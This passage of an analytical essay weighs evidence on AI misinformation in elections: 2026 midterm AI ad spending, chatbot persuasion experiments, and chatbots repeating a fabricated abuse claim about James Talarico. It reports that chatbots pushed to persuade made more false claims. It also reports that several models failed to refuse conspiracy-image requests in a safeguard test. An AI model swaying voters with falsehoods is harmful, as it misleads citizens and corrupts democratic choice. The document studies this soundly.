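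Much of this was slanted rewriting of real news, which Kapoor and Narayanan exclude from misinformation. The site also spread outright lies, including a story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, among them members of the US Congress. But Wack and colleagues describe the false stories as carefully crafted, and the many other articles as a backdrop that made the site look like a real newspaper. AI's clearest contribution was to that backdrop. Estimating what each lie would have cost to produce misses this contribution, which may have been valuable to the operators. Wack and colleagues did not measure whether the extra articles brought the site more readers.

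### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns have since taken up AI on a much larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began listing ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. It published its first count in May 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and its second that September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*. Greenwood (2026) reported the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* what share of the videos had no disclaimer at that point. The last figure comes from the journalism institute Poynter, as reported by Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

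| 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% |
| November | not given | $187 million | not given |

The comparable figure for the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua. The Wesleyan Media Project thinks its counts are too low, because it can include only ads that carry a disclaimer, that news media or an ad-tracking firm reported as AI-made, or that its own staff spotted and confirmed. Even so, AI ads were a small part of the campaign. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $137 million was about 2 percent of it.

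These sums are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them. They averaged over $600,000 per ad in October. Saving a few hundred dollars on production is trivial by comparison, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that reaching people is the expensive part.

The few-hundred-dollar ceiling also fails for at least one of the ads. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad that showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking beside the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". The scene never took place, and the ad had no disclaimer. Without AI, it would have taken two good lookalikes or a visual-effects team, which a few hundred dollars would not buy. The ceiling was based on fakes made with the AI of 2024. As AI video improves, matching it without AI becomes more expensive, so the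 comparison needs redoing for each generation of tools.

The spending total also does not measure deception. The Wesleyan Media Project includes the full cost of any ad with AI visuals, even if AI supplied only a background. A missing disclaimer does not show that an ad is deceptive either. One ad that Xinhua describes showed a Republican candidate in Florida hosting a party at which Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers can have mistaken that for real footage, though some may well have believed the Hochul scene. Nobody has published a count of the 2026 ads by deceptive intent, so there is no 2026 equivalent of the study's 39 out of 78.

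There is little sign that the ads worked. About 90 percent of them came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. But election results are a crude test of the ads' effect, since the losing side might have done even worse without them. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

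### What follows for open-weight models

The study does not separate open models from closed ones, so it offers only indirect evidence about open-weight models. It still supports a fairly strong inference about single fakes. If all AI together added little to what Photoshop and voice actors could already do, then open-weight models cannot have added much either.

The inference fails for large volumes of fakes, because AI did add something there, and it matters whether people could have got the same help from a closed model. Kapoor and Narayanan addressed this question with colleagues in a 2024 paper on marginal risk. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to describe the threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence that open models add to that risk, and how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The cost test covers only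 the existing risk, so by the paper's standard it is an incomplete case for releasing model weights.

DC Weekly more than doubled its output with a commercial model from OpenAI, so that kind of operation did not need open weights. Xinhua also reports that when the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, they failed to refuse requests for images that played on election conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes. If closed models make such pictures on request, an open model adds little for that purpose.

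However, Daepp and colleagues found that the safeguards in AI models noticeably limited what ordinary volunteers produced, though not what more technical users did. Open models could matter more to ordinary volunteers once someone packages these models in an app that needs no skill. A company that runs a closed model can also close an account when it discovers an operation like DC Weekly, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. How much this helps depends on how quickly the operators could switch to another model, which the 78 cases don't show.

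## Do demand and distribution limit what AI misinformation can do?

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI would change few votes even if it made fakes free and unlimited. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat misinformation as a market. The suppliers are people who earn money from clicks, partisans who want their side to win, and states that run influence operations. Nearly all attempts to reduce misinformation have targeted these suppliers, but Kapoor and Narayanan think the audience's demand for misinformation explains more of the problem.

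### The demand argument

People with a firm worldview look for claims that fit it, and some of those claims are false. A false story therefore does best among people who already agree with its general message. They are less sceptical of it, and some share it knowing it is false. People who disagree with the message are extremely hard to convince, however good the fake is. If AI adds more false stories, they compete for the attention of the same small group of partisans, who already consume a lot of misinformation.

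Demand for misinformation would explain why crude fakes work. Kapoor and Narayanan mention footage of unrelated events and video game clips, which can pass for news among viewers who want to believe the story.

They add that their argument may fit best in countries with polarised, close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well and voters can already get all the misinformation they want. By the same logic, extra supply could matter more where one party can reach far more voters than the other, or where many people have no firm loyalties.

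The 78 cases can't test this argument, because the spreadsheet doesn't record who saw a fake or who believed it. The argument also doesn't fit every kind of fake. A message that gives people the wrong polling date, or asks them to stay at home as the Biden robocall did, doesn't have to match their view of the world. Kapoor and Narayanan filed 11 of their 39 deceptive cases under voting misinformation, and demand may have little to do with some of those. A lie that reaches only a party's own supporters could also still affect an election by getting more of them to vote.

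### Evidence from advertising and sharing

A fake can change an election only if somebody makes it, enough voters see it, and some of them act differently. AI helps most with making the fake. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that reaching voters and persuading them are the hard parts. Voters have far more to read and watch than they have time for, and party loyalty and social identity shape their choices long before a campaign begins.

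The best evidence in the review concerns political advertising and campaign contact. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The average effect in their nine new experiments was also zero. Another team ran an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters and found small effects on turnout. A third team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates.

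These experiments tested real voters during real campaigns, so they deserve a lot of weight. But they tested ordinary campaigning, and a fabricated scandal in the last weeks of a race may work differently. The Facebook experiment also removed both sides' ads, whose effects on opinions of the candidates may have cancelled out.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier reached the same conclusion as Kapoor and Narayanan with a different argument. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (Schneier, 2025), he argued that people share a picture to show that they are on the same team, so whether it is true matters less. He offered no data, but Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in India, described something similar. He said his team had made an AI image of a candidate look cartoonish so that viewers would know it wasn't real, and that people who understood the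 message didn't care whether it was.

Schneier went too far when he added that this is why fact-checking doesn't work. Simon and Altay cite many studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs, although they hardly changed how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote.

If Schneier and Shrivastav are right, a picture can influence politics without fooling anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the AI cartoons that made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable before Indonesians elected him president. They cite the cartoons as evidence that AI wasn't spreading falsehoods in Indonesia. That is correct under their definition of misinformation, but it doesn't show that the cartoons had no effect. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that such cartoons would have cost very little to make without AI.

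*AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cited the study to argue that AI pessimists' fears might be overblown and that demand for misinformation deserved the attention instead. The headline goes further than the evidence, since Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure whether any fake changed a vote.

### Paid reach and fear of the law

Daepp and colleagues say that campaigns with money can get past the distribution bottleneck. They describe a large grey market in which campaigns hire influencers, pay content farms for posts, and message voters directly on encrypted apps.

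This doesn't refute the distribution claim, because buying an audience still costs money. It does show that the bottleneck holds back volunteers and small groups much more than a rich party or a state. Buying one can also go wrong. One person hired an operation to post comments on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

A more serious objection to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is that AI may make an audience cheaper to reach. Content farms can use it to test many more messages to see which attract attention, and troll groups can respond faster to whatever people are discussing that day. Posts reworded by AI are also harder to recognise as spam, so more of them presumably stay online. Daepp and colleagues don't estimate how much any of this saves.

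In their view, fear of the law and of a damaged reputation did more than cost or distribution to keep deceptive deepfakes scarce in 2024. One influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about facts. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, an AI start-up founder, stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry and the prime minister said deepfakes should be banned. He later put visible watermarks on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a successful Instagram page and a marketing firm, said he would get no more work if people in his small industry caught him doing something shady.

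ElevenLabs' introduction of a $1 monthly fee for its voice-cloning software provides a rough test of this explanation. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of the software afterward. Daepp and colleagues think the fee itself mattered less than the payment account, which ties a cloned voice to an identifiable person. That is plausible, although any charge will put off some casual users.

Daepp and colleagues also point to sexual deepfakes and scam ads, which did spread widely. Scammers are already breaking the law, and the makers of "nudifying" apps work where the law is unclear or nobody enforces it. Neither group has a reputation to protect. But these cases also fit Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier point that scams and sexual images don't need a large audience.

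Fear of the law can't be the only reason people held back, because foreign troll groups had little to fear and, as far as anyone can tell, they didn't flood the 2024 elections with deepfakes either. A better explanation may be that demand for misinformation was already met, so more fakes would have gained them little. Daepp and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a deceptive portrayal has to fit what people already believe or find plausible. But people find many things plausible that they don't yet believe, especially about a candidate they hardly know.

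### Conversations that change minds

The claim that outsiders are extremely hard to convince looks weakest for conversations with chatbots, which Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023 called the biggest threat. Two large sets of experiments, published in Nature and Science in December 2025, found that such conversations shift political views.

For the Nature paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants said how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, then chatted with a randomly assigned bot that argued for one of the candidates (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers had told the bots to be respectful and to rely on facts. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times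 the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 participants, and Poland, with 2,118. The bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The smaller American effect fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that voters are hard to persuade in polarised races, although Poland's presidential race was also polarised and very close. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the bots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

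*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation.

Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so the risk that worried Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023 seems to depend more on conversation than on personalisation.

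Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 percent accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when they gave it other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, thinks a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. In the Nature experiments, bots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than the others in all three countries.

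In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand said the findings contradict the usual view that people hardly ever change their minds about politics. The findings are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that outsiders resist outright lies, because one model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to use made-up information. But a chatbot that persuades outsiders with a long list of claims, a fifth or more of them false, still spreads misinformation to them.

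Open-weight models can be about as persuasive as closed ones. Llama 3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, moved opinions by about 6 points. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the system wasn't fully open.

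The main objection to these experiments is that researchers recruited the participants. The American, Canadian and Polish participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and the British ones were paid volunteers. Rand concedes that getting people to talk to a political bot at all is "a high bar to clear". Hackenburg and colleagues write that people may not choose to hold long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey, which they call a "critical bottleneck". Kapoor and Narayanan's distribution bottleneck is stricter for chatbots than for images, because a voter has to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot but can take in a picture at a glance.

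In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. At follow-up five to ten months later, AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

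The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in this experiment, yet campaign contact had no average effect on votes in the field experiments that Simon and Altay cite. This may be partly because people change their minds more easily about a policy than about a candidate. It probably also matters that participants in this experiment had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, while voters at home haven't. AI's effects are therefore also likely to be smaller in a real campaign than in the laboratory.

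Suppose a campaign messages 100,000 opponents of a policy and 1 percent of them stay for a full conversation. If 48 percent of those 1,000 people change sides, the campaign gains 480 supporters, or about half a percent of the people it approached. Many of them would probably return to their original position within a year.

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, however, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) that the experiments probably understate real effects, because people use AI continually in search engines and messaging apps and may trust it more there. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives some support to the point about trust. It found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought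 it was politically biased. A party's own bot may therefore do badly with the other side's voters, and an assistant that seems neutral could do better.

### The Talarico video

*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people already use chatbots to find information about elections. In October 2026, some of these chatbots repeated a lie about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas.

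The day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, in which a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico's accused him of abuse. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real Zyon Lewis, whose identity the video used, said he was not the man in it. The analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in 2024.

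At first the video spread in much the same way as the fake Pentagon picture in 2023, which large accounts had shared. Shalev (2026) wrote in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, a post in a partisan newsletter, that fifteen bots shared the video at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it.

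The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official who wrote the Council's article, concludes that AI has become "a distribution method" as well as a way to make content. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without targeting chatbots.

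NewsGuard tested the chatbots' answers but didn't measure how many voters asked, so the 850,000 views don't measure the chatbots' reach. Few people would ask a chatbot about such an accusation unless they had already heard of it, so the chatbots probably confirmed the rumour more often than they introduced it.

Even so, the episode is a problem for the demand argument. People eager to believe a story have little reason to check it, so those who asked the tool were more likely to be in doubt. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such people to be hard to fool, but here they got confirmation of the story from a tool with no obvious political side.

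Brandt blames a "data void", a period when a false claim is online and nothing reliable contradicts it yet. An earlier test fits her explanation. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. All of them corrected the false premise. NPR published its results at the end of August, so reliable reports had probably had time to appear. Chatbots may repeat a new lie for only a day or two, but that can be long enough to matter during early voting.

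### Fixing institutions or curbing AI

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that no quick technical fix or targeted regulation can solve the information problem. They blame political polarisation, which has increased mistrust of the media, and the steep fall in journalism's revenues over two decades. Following the historian Sam Lebovic, they link better information to the larger task of strengthening democratic institutions. They suggest that alarm about AI is oddly comforting because it makes the problem seem simple to solve. Simon and Altay similarly warn that focusing on AI can distract from voter disenfranchisement, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists.

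The Talarico case supports the point about journalism. Brandt warns that cuts to newsrooms and fact-checking could make data voids worse, and a chatbot can't pass on a rebuttal that nobody has written. But she also wants AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when reliable information is scarce, a modest technical measure that might have helped in Texas.

Daepp and colleagues also give reasons to keep trying to limit the supply of deepfakes. If the threat of prosecution and traceable payments discouraged Indian creators from making them, laws and identity checks had some effect. They recommend verifying the identities of people who use AI tools, but warn that governments could abuse the resulting records to suppress speech.

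Kapoor and Narayanan say that studying the demand for misinformation is a much more effective way to find remedies, but their essay doesn't name a measure that has reduced that demand. Reviving newspapers and restoring trust would take many years, and neither is a reason to delay smaller fixes to AI tools.
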